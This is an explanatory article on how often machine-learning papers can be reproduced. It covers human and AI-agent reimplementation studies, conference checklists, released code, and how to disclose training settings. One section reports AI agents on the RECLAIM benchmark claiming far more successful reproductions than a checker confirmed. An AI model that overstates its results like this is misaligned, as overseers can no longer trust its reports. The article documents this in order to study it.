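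Authors' replies are the best hint that missing details decide many outcomes. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers, often to ask about unclear or missing details. He succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. If all 22 successes depended on the replies, the success rate from the papers alone would have been 140 of 255, or 55%. But authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff notes that a reply can make the reader more willing to keep trying.

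The results in the last two rows are partly circular, because Raff measured readability by the number of readings needed to write a nearly complete program. A paper with missing details therefore scores badly almost by definition.

The study offers little evidence about neural networks. Raff had a special interest in older techniques such as nearest-neighbor search and linear models, and some of the methods were so common that lecture notes could supply the missing details. Only 28 of the papers were about deep learning, and 27 of those attempts succeeded, so there is only one failure to explain. The standard was also loose enough that the rebuilt DIIN model, which ended less than a point short, would probably have passed.

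Raff didn't record why attempts failed. From memory, he listed the main reasons as unclear notation, missing steps, gradients that the reader had to derive, and missing hyperparameters or similar small details.

### Papers with code and papers without it

Released code made a larger difference in a study whose researchers used it. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight that needed new data or special hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. They used the original code where they could find it and didn't contact the papers' authors.

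The team reproduced at least part of the results for 6 of the 7 papers with public code and data (86%), and for 5 of the 15 with public data only (33%). With so few papers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. For one of the six, the reproduced part was a single experiment out of the paper's ten, the only one the team completed.

Code probably helped partly by saving time. The team ran out of time on 12 of the 22 papers and finished every experiment for only three. Without code, it had to write the whole method within the 40 hours, whereas one of Raff's successes took four and a half years of on-and-off work. Gundersen and colleagues think Raff's 63.5% success rate is probably too high, because the sample leaned toward statistical methods and one person gained experience from paper to paper. The second reason is doubtful, since Raff found no link between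 success and the year of the first attempt.

The two studies seem to disagree about missing hyperparameters, but Raff's is the better guide because it is larger. Gundersen and colleagues concluded that stating hyperparameters isn't associated with success, because they reproduced, at least in part, four of the six papers that left them out. Four out of six is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 22% and 96%, a range that includes Raff's 38%.

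Problems with data looked more serious. In five papers, the dataset the team found online didn't match the description, and all five attempts failed. So did all four attempts on papers that didn't explain how the data was split into training and test sets. Rim and colleagues had likewise blamed most of their shortfall on data. Gundersen and colleagues ranked the problems using a statistical model with 20 kinds of problem as inputs, but they fitted it to only 22 papers and didn't test it on others. A model with that many inputs can fit almost any pattern in so small a sample, so the ranking isn't reliable.

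Later work extrapolates from small studies like this one. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* estimates that the share of reproducible AI papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The estimate combines success rates from an earlier study with how well newer papers document their work. Nobody tried to reproduce the newer papers, so any error in the earlier rates carries over into the estimate.

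### How closely scores match

*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) compared individual scores instead of judging whole papers. It searched for papers about reproduction and collected 549 scores that someone had tried to obtain again under conditions as close as possible to the original. In 36 cases the attempt produced no score. Of the other 513, 77 (15%) matched the original exactly. The review gives this figure as 14.03% because it includes the 36 attempts without a score in the total.

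Most of the exact matches seem to come from one study, in which Wieling and colleagues gave a master's student eight hours to rerun the experiments in each of ten papers with public code and data. The student obtained 94 scores, 60 of them identical to the originals. The review's totals appear to include these scores. If they do, 17 of the remaining 419 (4%) matched exactly.

An exact match is a very strict test, because a different seed is enough to fail it, so the size of the differences is more informative. About three fifths of the scores that differed were off by more than 1% of the original score, and about a quarter by more than 5%. On a score of 90, 5% is 4.5 points. Leaving out gradient-norm clipping typically lowered the scores of Reimers and Gurevych's sequence taggers by 0.3 to 0.8 points, so that omission alone would rarely explain a difference that large.

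The new score was lower than the original in 258 of the 436 cases where they differed (59%). Chance alone would make about half of them lower. Belz and colleagues call the reason unclear. Missing settings would lower the new scores, because the original researchers had usually tuned the settings they used. The new scores would also tend to be lower if the original papers reported the best of several runs. When the original score is the best of five runs and the new score comes from a single run, the new score is lower five times out of six. If a little over a quarter of the original scores were the best of five runs and the rest came from single runs, about 59% of the new scores would be lower even with no missing settings.

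Counts of successful reproductions depend partly on who judges success. In REPROLANG, a 2020 contest in reproducing language-processing papers, four teams tried to reproduce the same paper about grading language learners' essays. All four found similarly large deviations from the published scores, but only one concluded that the reproduction had failed.

Researchers who reimplement several systems for the same task can check whether the systems still rank in the same order. Rodrigues and colleagues recreated six systems from a 2018 contest on understanding arguments, working from the descriptions, the released code or both. One score was identical, the others were within 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranking didn't change. However, the contest's data contained accidental clues to the right answers, and all the systems scored much lower on a corrected version, so the original scores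 had overstated how well they understood arguments.

### Students and released code

Reruns also fail often, mostly for reasons unrelated to training settings. For a university course, Storks, Yu and colleagues looked for recent language-processing papers whose results students could reproduce from the released code and data (*NLP Reproducibility For All*, 2023). They considered 24 papers and could accurately reproduce only three within their limits on time and hardware. Common obstacles were long training times, code that didn't run on their computers and incomplete documentation, and some results didn't match. Gundersen and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which running the released materials worked for 25%, 26% and 32% of papers.

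Each of the 93 students then reran one of the three papers that had worked. Their results were on average within 3% of the published ones, whatever their level of skill, as expected given that the team had picked these papers because they could be reproduced. Setup time varied much more, from under an hour to nearly 30 hours, compared with two hours for the researchers. The students' programming experience and knowledge of the models explained at most 18.5% of this variation. Storks and colleagues found that the original authors' documentation, coding practice and ease of access to data mattered more.

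Released code usually contains the authors' training settings, so failures to reproduce results with that code give a rough idea of how often reproduction fails for other reasons. A low success rate for reimplementation does not by itself show that undocumented settings caused most of the failures.

### AI agents that rebuild papers

AI agents now make it possible to attempt many papers under the same conditions. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could rebuild 20 papers from ICML 2024, a large machine-learning conference, without access to the authors' code. Each paper has a rubric, written with one of its authors, that breaks the work into small requirements, 8,316 in total across the 20 papers. A language model marks each requirement as met or not met, and the agent's score on a paper is the weighted share met.

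Some requirements concern only whether the code looks right, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match. An agent can therefore get a high score without reproducing any result. Suppose a rubric covers two results and gives equal weight to the code, the run and the match for each. An agent that writes correct code for both, runs one and matches neither gets 50%.

The best agent in the main test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were working toward a doctorate in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts per paper averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. Early on, o1 scored higher than the people, but its score barely rose after the first hour.

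Missing details explain only part of these low scores, because both the agents and the people received clarifications from the original authors. Even with this help, skilled people met fewer than half of the requirements in 48 hours, so time was probably a major limit.

Agents have since improved much. *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (The Decoder, August 2026) reports a PaperBench score of 93 for Alibaba's model. The article doesn't specify whether this is for the full benchmark or a cheaper version that grades only the code, on which o1 scored 43.4% in 2025. Alibaba also gave the model a paper on choosing training data for reasoning models, with no starter code. In about five days, the model wrote 7,600 lines of code, ran 33 training jobs and reproduced all six of the paper's main results. If the 93 is for the full benchmark, the low scores of 2025 were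 mainly due to the agents' limitations rather than the papers.

Hugging Face organized an event in which participants used coding agents to check papers from ICML 2026, claim by claim. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports 6,816 attempts on 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. Only 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single attempt can give the wrong verdict on a paper.

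Agents' own reports of success are also unreliable. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four agents on 100 papers in their benchmark, RECLAIM. The agents claimed 128 successes in 400 runs, but a separate language model that checked the logs and files confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 successes and had 10 confirmed, while another claimed 19 although 27 of its runs had succeeded.

### Where the agents' attempts without code went wrong

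RECLAIM is the closest thing to a count of failures by cause. For 33 papers the authors had released no code, and the four agents made 132 attempts on them. Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model sort the attempts into types. Their totals for the main types give this breakdown:

| Outcome without code | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 13 |
| Wrote the method but checked nothing against the paper | 38 |
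| Ran the wrong experiment | 24 |
| Followed the procedure but missed the target | 15 |
| Never started an experiment | 10 |
| Other, or not labeled | 32 |

None of the failure types covers details the paper left out, and the study can't show how many of the 15 attempts that followed the procedure but missed the target did so because of an undocumented setting. Such a setting is the most obvious possible cause, but attempts can miss without one. The same thing happened in 37 of 132 attempts where the agents had the authors' training code, and in 24 of 136 where they also had the trained parameters. Agents with the code probably missed the target more often because more of them got far enough to produce a meaningful score.

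Released files don't always show which settings a paper used. For seven papers, the configuration file or the description published with the model gave a different setting from the paper. An agent that measured the wrong released version of a model could get a plausible number for a different experiment, and stronger agents made this mistake at least as often as weaker ones.

The agents that succeeded in rebuilding a method checked its parts against numbers in the paper before starting compute-heavy training, much as the DIIN team had compared parameter counts. Failed runs used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most of those agents stopped with compute left to look for the cause.

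RECLAIM also shows how the choice of papers affects a success rate. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, recent models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, an earlier test in which agents rerun released code. But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code its designers could already run. The papers in RECLAIM had released code, data and trained parameters, but nobody had first confirmed that their results could be reproduced, and the best agent failed on more than half of them. RECLAIM's agents were also weaker than the best available in late 2026, so the difference in success rates probably comes from both the test and the agents.

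### Small losses in a pass-or-fail count

The case reports describe rebuilt models that fell a point or two short of the reported results even after weeks of repairs, while Raff succeeded with 27 of 28 deep-learning papers. Many of the rebuilt models in the case reports would have passed Raff's test, so the findings are consistent. Perhaps most people who rebuild a neural model get close to the reported accuracy but few match it.

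Counts of successful reimplementations are poorly suited to detecting the effect of clipping or batching by length. A rebuilt model that loses half a point without clipping counts as a success under a loose standard. It counts as a failure under a strict one, but so does a model that differs only in its random seed. Only a large effect, such as training that collapses without clipping, would reliably turn a success into a failure, and the count would not show the cause.

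Even if a missing setting did change the success rate, a count would need many papers to detect it. Suppose that reimplementation succeeds for 65% of papers that state how they clipped and for 55% of papers that clipped without mentioning it. With success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of papers that each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

$$n\approx\frac{7.8\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

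Here $n$ is about 370, so the study would need about 740 papers, nearly three times as many as Raff attempted. The researcher would also have to find out which of the authors who don't mention clipping had used it.

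## What to share: code, settings and records

Readers depend on authors to disclose whether they used clipping. Large conferences now ask authors about their training details, and many authors release code. But an author can answer every question honestly and still leave out the clipping threshold and the rule for forming batches, although a few lines in an appendix would cover both.

### What conferences ask in 2026

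NeurIPS (2026) requires a checklist with every submission. Authors of language-processing papers fill in a different one from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main conferences in that field. Both lists also cover ethics and social impact. On training, they compare as follows:

| Topic | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Training details | data splits, hyperparameters, how the authors chose them, optimizer | setup, hyperparameter search, best values, how the authors selected the final model |
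| Number of parameters | no question | yes |
| Software | exact command and environment, for authors who release code | versions and settings of existing packages |
| Variation between runs | error bars | error bars, and whether a score is a mean, a maximum or a single run |
| Gradient clipping | no question | no question |
| Choice of sentences for each batch | no question | no question |

Suppose a team publishes a translation paper that gives the optimizer, learning rate, dropout rate and a batch size of 4,096 tokens. The paper also describes the hyperparameter search, reports error bars over five seeds and names the software versions. The team never set a clipping threshold, so the Hugging Face trainer limited the gradient norm to 1.0 without their noticing. They could still answer "yes" to every question on either list, even though the paper doesn't mention clipping.

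NeurIPS asks for the training details that a reader needs to understand the results, but authors who consider clipping routine may believe they have given these details without mentioning it. ACL Rolling Review asks for the best values found in the hyperparameter search, but nobody searched for the clipping threshold. Its question about packages comes closest to covering the threshold, which is a setting of an existing package, but the examples it gives are tools for preprocessing, normalization and evaluation. None of the questions covers batch composition.

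Another NeurIPS question is whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results. If an undocumented setting affects those results, "yes" is the wrong answer, but authors can't know this without an ablation. The answers are also brief. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) answers the question on training details with "yes" and a sentence that points to two of its sections. The brevity matters little there because the paper trains no neural network, but authors who left out a clipping threshold could write the same sentence.

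### What the checklists changed

NeurIPS first used a checklist in reviewing in 2019, together with a policy that encouraged authors to release code and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, by Joelle Pineau and colleagues, reports that about 40% of submissions and 74.4% of final papers came with code, compared with fewer than half of final papers in 2018. The policy may have caused part of the rise. Reviewers confirmed the code for only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors reported it. Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful, and Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the program had improved the papers.

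Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analyzed the checklists of 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared ten of the items with a baseline of 50 papers from 2018, which had been checked by hand for *Show Your Work* before the checklist existed. Authors reported eight of the ten items, including hyperparameters, more often than in the baseline.

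The comparison probably overstates the checklist's effect, because the later figures are self-reported. In the 2018 sample, 30% of papers came with code, while 47.5% of accepted papers in the later data reported a link to code. Magnusson and colleagues estimate that the true share was about 33%, if authors overstated it as much as NeurIPS authors did in 2019. A sample of 50 papers is too small to distinguish 30% from 33%. Reporting rates also barely changed between the four conferences, so any improvement came at the start.

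Submissions with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" to every item were accepted less often than this trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some people ticked every box just to get through the form, so a perfect checklist may not mean that the paper is complete.

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing checklist answers to make authors more careful, and conferences later did so. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected all 3,214 checklists from that conference. In the main track, 281 of 1,809 checklists (15.5%) contained contradictions, such as saying that the paper used no data, code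 or models and also that it documented them. When a "no" to a detailed question required an explanation, authors wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing, in 44.9% of cases. Word counts are a crude measure, since "we ran no hyperparameter search" is short and sufficient.

Authors did better on the experimental questions than on those about ethics and risk. But Jinnath and Zhao checked the form of the answers, not whether the papers contained the promised details. Nobody in these studies tried to reimplement the papers' methods, so the checklists' effect on reimplementation is unknown. The closest measure is the reviewers' estimate, on a five-point scale, of how reproducible each paper was. Papers with a link to code scored 0.30 points higher than those without, the largest gap for any item.

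### The dispute over released code

Code contains the choices its authors made even when they didn't notice making them, so it can reveal settings that a checklist misses. Together with the library versions, it also determines the default settings. Engstrom and colleagues could list nine additions to PPO only because OpenAI had published its code. In the 2019 NeurIPS survey, reviewers looked at the code in 2,255 of the 5,298 reviews where it was available, and found it useful in 1,315.

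Pineau and colleagues list the objections they heard most often to a code policy and reply to each:

- Some data is confidential. Authors can add results on a public dataset.
- Some software is proprietary. Many authors from industry nevertheless supplied code by the final deadline, and their papers had a higher acceptance rate than those from universities.
- Some experiments need too much computing power for anyone to repeat. Other teams reproduced both BERT and the game-playing system AlphaGo within months.
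- A rerun repeats any mistakes in the code. Pineau and colleagues agree that writing a method anew has significant value, but they point out that the original code makes this much easier.

Raff, who attempted the 255 papers, and Andrew Farris go further in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022). They value released code but argue that conferences have focused almost entirely on it, despite strong evidence that it won't solve the problem. They want conference tracks and rewards for reproducibility research, and guidance for reviewers on judging it. Independent tests are rare. The 2019 challenge produced 84 reviewed reports for a conference that had accepted about 1,420 papers.

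Rerunning a paper's code can reproduce its result without showing what caused it. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) cites a review of metric learning, in which networks learn to place similar items close together. Papers had introduced new layers and optimizers along with their new methods, which made the methods' gains look larger than they were. Anyone who reran the code would get the published gain and could wrongly credit the method alone. Someone who reimplemented only the described method would not get that gain, and might then look for its cause.

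*Reproducible Research* (2019) notes that code can also differ from its paper even when the code is technically correct. This is a reason to release code, because otherwise nobody could find the discrepancy. But the released code doesn't always show which version produced the results. For example, the people who rebuilt DIIN found that the optimizer switch described in the paper was commented out in the released program.

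*Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) warns that released code may not run, may leave out critical details or may not reproduce the published results. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* reports that authors sometimes share only pseudocode or a skeleton of the program. Even a complete program may support many configurations, so authors also need to publish the exact command and configuration file for each result.

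Both sides favor releasing code and mainly disagree about how much it achieves. A reader can combine the two approaches by first writing the model from the paper, which tests the description, and opening the code only if the scores differ, to look for settings the paper left out.

### What good materials secured in one case

In 2017, Nisioi and colleagues published an LSTM model that rewrites English sentences in simpler words and is much like the translation models of the time. They released unusually good materials with it: the training and evaluation code, the trained models, a list of dependencies, and instructions that included the expected results. Arvan, Pina and Parde tried to reproduce those results in *Reproducibility of Exploring Neural Text Simplification Models* (2022).

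Nisioi and colleagues had included a recipe for rebuilding their computing environment, but it failed because it relied on an operating system, a version of Python and a neural-network library that were no longer supported. Arvan and colleagues found a substitute that ran only on older graphics cards. The web page with the original dataset had disappeared, and the repository lacked the scripts used to filter the data, but it did contain the filtered data. Some configuration files were also missing, so Arvan and colleagues recreated them from the paper.

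The code also revealed three bugs that readers could not have found from the paper. All three affected the better of the two models, which started from pretrained word embeddings. The program included the development and test sentences in the text used to train the embeddings. It also swapped the vocabularies of the reading and writing parts of the network. Finally, a missing step set the embeddings to zero. Nisioi and colleagues confirmed the first two bugs and hadn't yet replied about the third.

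Reruns gave these BLEU scores with the original scoring script:

| Version | Plain model | Model with pretrained embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Published output | 84.51 | 87.50 |
| Released model, run again | 86.53 | 89.40 |
| Retrained by Cooper and Shardlow | 87.46 | 80.75 |
| Retrained by Arvan and colleagues, with bugs fixed | 88.81 | 87.04 |

Arvan and colleagues matched the published scores exactly when they scored the original output files. The released models, without retraining, scored about two points higher than the published output. Settings for generating text, rather than training settings, are a likely reason. The same output file from the plain model also scored between 84.20 and 85.60, depending on the scoring script.

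The model with pretrained embeddings scored 3 points higher than the plain one in the original paper, but 6.7 and 1.8 points lower in the two retrainings. Arvan and colleagues found the original difference statistically significant (p = 0.0079). Their test resampled the test sentences and compared two fixed sets of output, so it couldn't show whether the ranking would hold after retraining. Each team ran each model only once, so seed variation may explain the reversal. Arvan and colleagues also chose their checkpoint by perplexity on the development data, while Nisioi and colleagues had tuned for BLEU and another text score.

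The released materials made it possible to reproduce the published number, find the bugs and retrain the model in about three hours on one graphics card. They weren't enough to reproduce the main comparison between the models, and they didn't provide a working software environment five years later. A written record of the settings would have stayed useful for longer. Nisioi and colleagues trained with the OpenNMT toolkit, which, according to Morishita and colleagues, sorted sentences by source length. Someone who now moves the model to a newer toolkit may get a different sorting rule without knowing it.

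### Disclosures that cost little

The exact number of parameters acts as a checksum, a number that reveals a copying error without showing where it is. Take one LSTM layer with 1,000 cells that reads 1,000 numbers at each word. It has four sets of weights, each with a matrix for the input, a matrix for the hidden state and a list of 1,000 constants (biases):

$$4\,(1{,}000\times1{,}000+1{,}000\times1{,}000+1{,}000)=8{,}004{,}000.$$

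PyTorch's version keeps two lists of biases in each set, which gives 8,008,000. An older design called the peephole LSTM, in which the gates also take the memory cell as input, adds 3,000 parameters to the first figure of 8,004,000, for a total of 8,007,000. Papers usually round such numbers, and all three become 8.0 million. Readers can use the exact figure to check whether the layers match, and separate counts for each part of the network narrow the search. Arvan and colleagues report that 50 million of their model's 84 million parameters belong to the embeddings. A mismatch in the count led the DIIN team to a missing block. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* already included the parameter count in 2021, but authors may give a rounded number. Clipping and batching don't change the count, so they need other records.

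Authors can have the training program save every setting, including defaults, to a file when it starts. Library version numbers let a reader look up defaults, but only while the old documentation exists. The file should record the values in the running program rather than the configuration the author typed, because the two can differ. LeWorldModel's training script, for example, sets the width of the action input at run time.

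A paper can state its rule for choosing a checkpoint in one sentence that gives the metric, the data, the scoring interval, and whether the authors kept the best checkpoint or the last. "Best BLEU on the development set, scored every 1,000 updates, 60 checkpoints" is enough.

A training log needs only four numbers per update: the loss, the learning rate, the number of real tokens and the gradient norm before clipping. PyTorch's clipping function already returns that norm. At four bytes per number, the log of a run as long as OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps takes up about 1.3 megabytes. Readers can use the log to see how often clipping acted and whether their own gradients are on the same scale.

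A reader can tell from the first line of the training log, without seeing the code, whether the program sums or averages the loss. This matters because a clipping threshold means something different in each case. An untrained model that chooses among 10,000 words with about equal probability has a loss of $\ln 10{,}000\approx9.2$ per word. If the log starts near 9.2, the program averages the loss over words. If it starts near 267 and the sentences average 29 words, the program sums the loss over each sentence.

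### How much tuning a score took

Authors also rarely report how many settings they tried before they found the best one. *Show Your Work* proposes a curve that shows the validation score a reader should expect after $n$ trials with randomly drawn settings. Authors can calculate it from the trials they ran anyway:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*]=\sum_v v\left(\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\right).$$

Here $v$ runs over the scores in the search, and $\hat P(V\le v)$ is the share of trials that scored $v$ or lower. The bracketed term is the probability that the best of $n$ trials scores exactly $v$.

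Suppose the authors of a new model tried four random settings and got 60, 80, 86 and 88, while the baseline got 82, 83, 84 and 85. A reader with two trials could draw 16 equally likely pairs of the new model's scores, if repeats are possible. The best score is 88 in seven of them, 86 in five, 80 in three and 60 in one, so the expected score is

$$\frac{7\times88+5\times86+3\times80+60}{16}\approx84.1.$$

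The same calculation for other budgets gives:

| Trials | New model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5 | 83.5 |
| 2 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 3 | 86.1 | 84.4 |
| 4 | 86.9 | 84.6 |

A paper that reports only the best scores would show the new model ahead, 88 to 85. Someone who rebuilds both models with one guess at the settings should expect the baseline to score five points higher. *Show Your Work* reports the same pattern in real models that classify movie reviews by sentiment. With fewer than 10 trials, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had a higher expected score than a convolutional network, but with more trials the network's was higher.

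The formula assumes randomly drawn settings, so it doesn't suit tuning by hand, which is common. The curve also reflects only the settings that the authors varied. If every trial used the same clipping threshold, the curve can't show how much worse the results would be without clipping. Authors could easily fix this by including "no clipping" among the options in the search.

### Five lines on clipping and batching

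A complete disclosure of both tricks for a translation model could read as follows:

1. We clip the gradient by its global norm over all parameters, at 1.0, and never by value.
2. The loss is the mean over all real target tokens in an update, across processors and micro-batches, and we clip once per update, just before AdamW.
3. We sort sentence pairs by source length, then target length, within shuffled runs of 100,000 pairs, and fill each batch to 4,096 target tokens, padding included.
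4. We reshuffle the pairs every epoch and train on the finished batches in random order.
5. Padding has its own token, which we mask in attention and in the loss, and we drop pairs with more than 256 tokens on either side.

This takes a little over 100 words, and every phrase specifies a choice that could change the results of the experiments or calculations above, such as how the program averages the loss or orders the batches.

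Authors who used neither trick should write "no gradient clipping, random batches". Otherwise a reader can't tell whether they left clipping out, used a default or forgot to mention the setting. The five lines don't replace the code, because they cover only two tricks and the author may describe those wrongly. But the lines will still be readable when the code no longer runs.

### Why authors leave such details out

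A paper can report its clipping threshold in an appendix, so lack of space can't explain omitting it, though that is the usual excuse. NeurIPS (2026) still limits the main text to nine pages but sets no limit on appendices.

Anonymity is a better reason to hold back code. Reviewers at NeurIPS don't know who wrote a paper, so authors have to remove names, usernames and links from any code they submit. Magnusson and colleagues suggest letting authors submit code and appendices a week after the main deadline. Authors can state a clipping threshold without identifying themselves, and anonymity ends when the conference accepts the paper.

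Companies may want to protect their data or a new method for competitive or intellectual property reasons, and NeurIPS accepts "the code is proprietary" as a reason not to release code. A competitor would probably gain little from learning that the gradient-norm limit was 1.0, but a company that withholds its whole training recipe withholds that setting too.

Habit is probably the main reason these two tricks go unreported. Authors learn what to report by reading earlier papers, which often omit clipping and batching. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* also mentions another reason, lack of time to tidy up the code. Reviewers can help change the habit. NeurIPS tells them that a superbly written paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce its results, and a reviewer who asked about clipping would be applying that standard. Adding a question about clipping to the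 checklists would put it to every author.

### What laboratories and open projects publish

The companies behind the strongest language models share much less than conferences expect from academic papers. OpenAI kept the full details of its reasoning models proprietary, and DeepSeek didn't publish R1's training pipeline or data.

A company that publishes its code may still leave out the settings. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined code released by the social network X and found that the dependencies, configurations and tuning procedures that determine how the live system behaves are routinely absent. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code that runs. X's code isn't a language model's training program, but a training program released without its configuration files would have the same gap, and those files usually contain the clipping threshold and the batching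 rule.

Fully open projects show that developers can share more. Donaghy and colleagues published OPEN-1B's gradient-norm limit, the median norm, the share of updates above the limit and the rule for skipping bad updates. The K2-V2 developers reported how much padding remained after packing and how they handled texts that were too long. The Tulu 3 team disclosed the averaging error in its own code.

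These records are useful mainly for models of similar size, trained with a similar batch size and optimizer. Settings from an open model may not have the same effect in a reimplementation of a much larger proprietary one.
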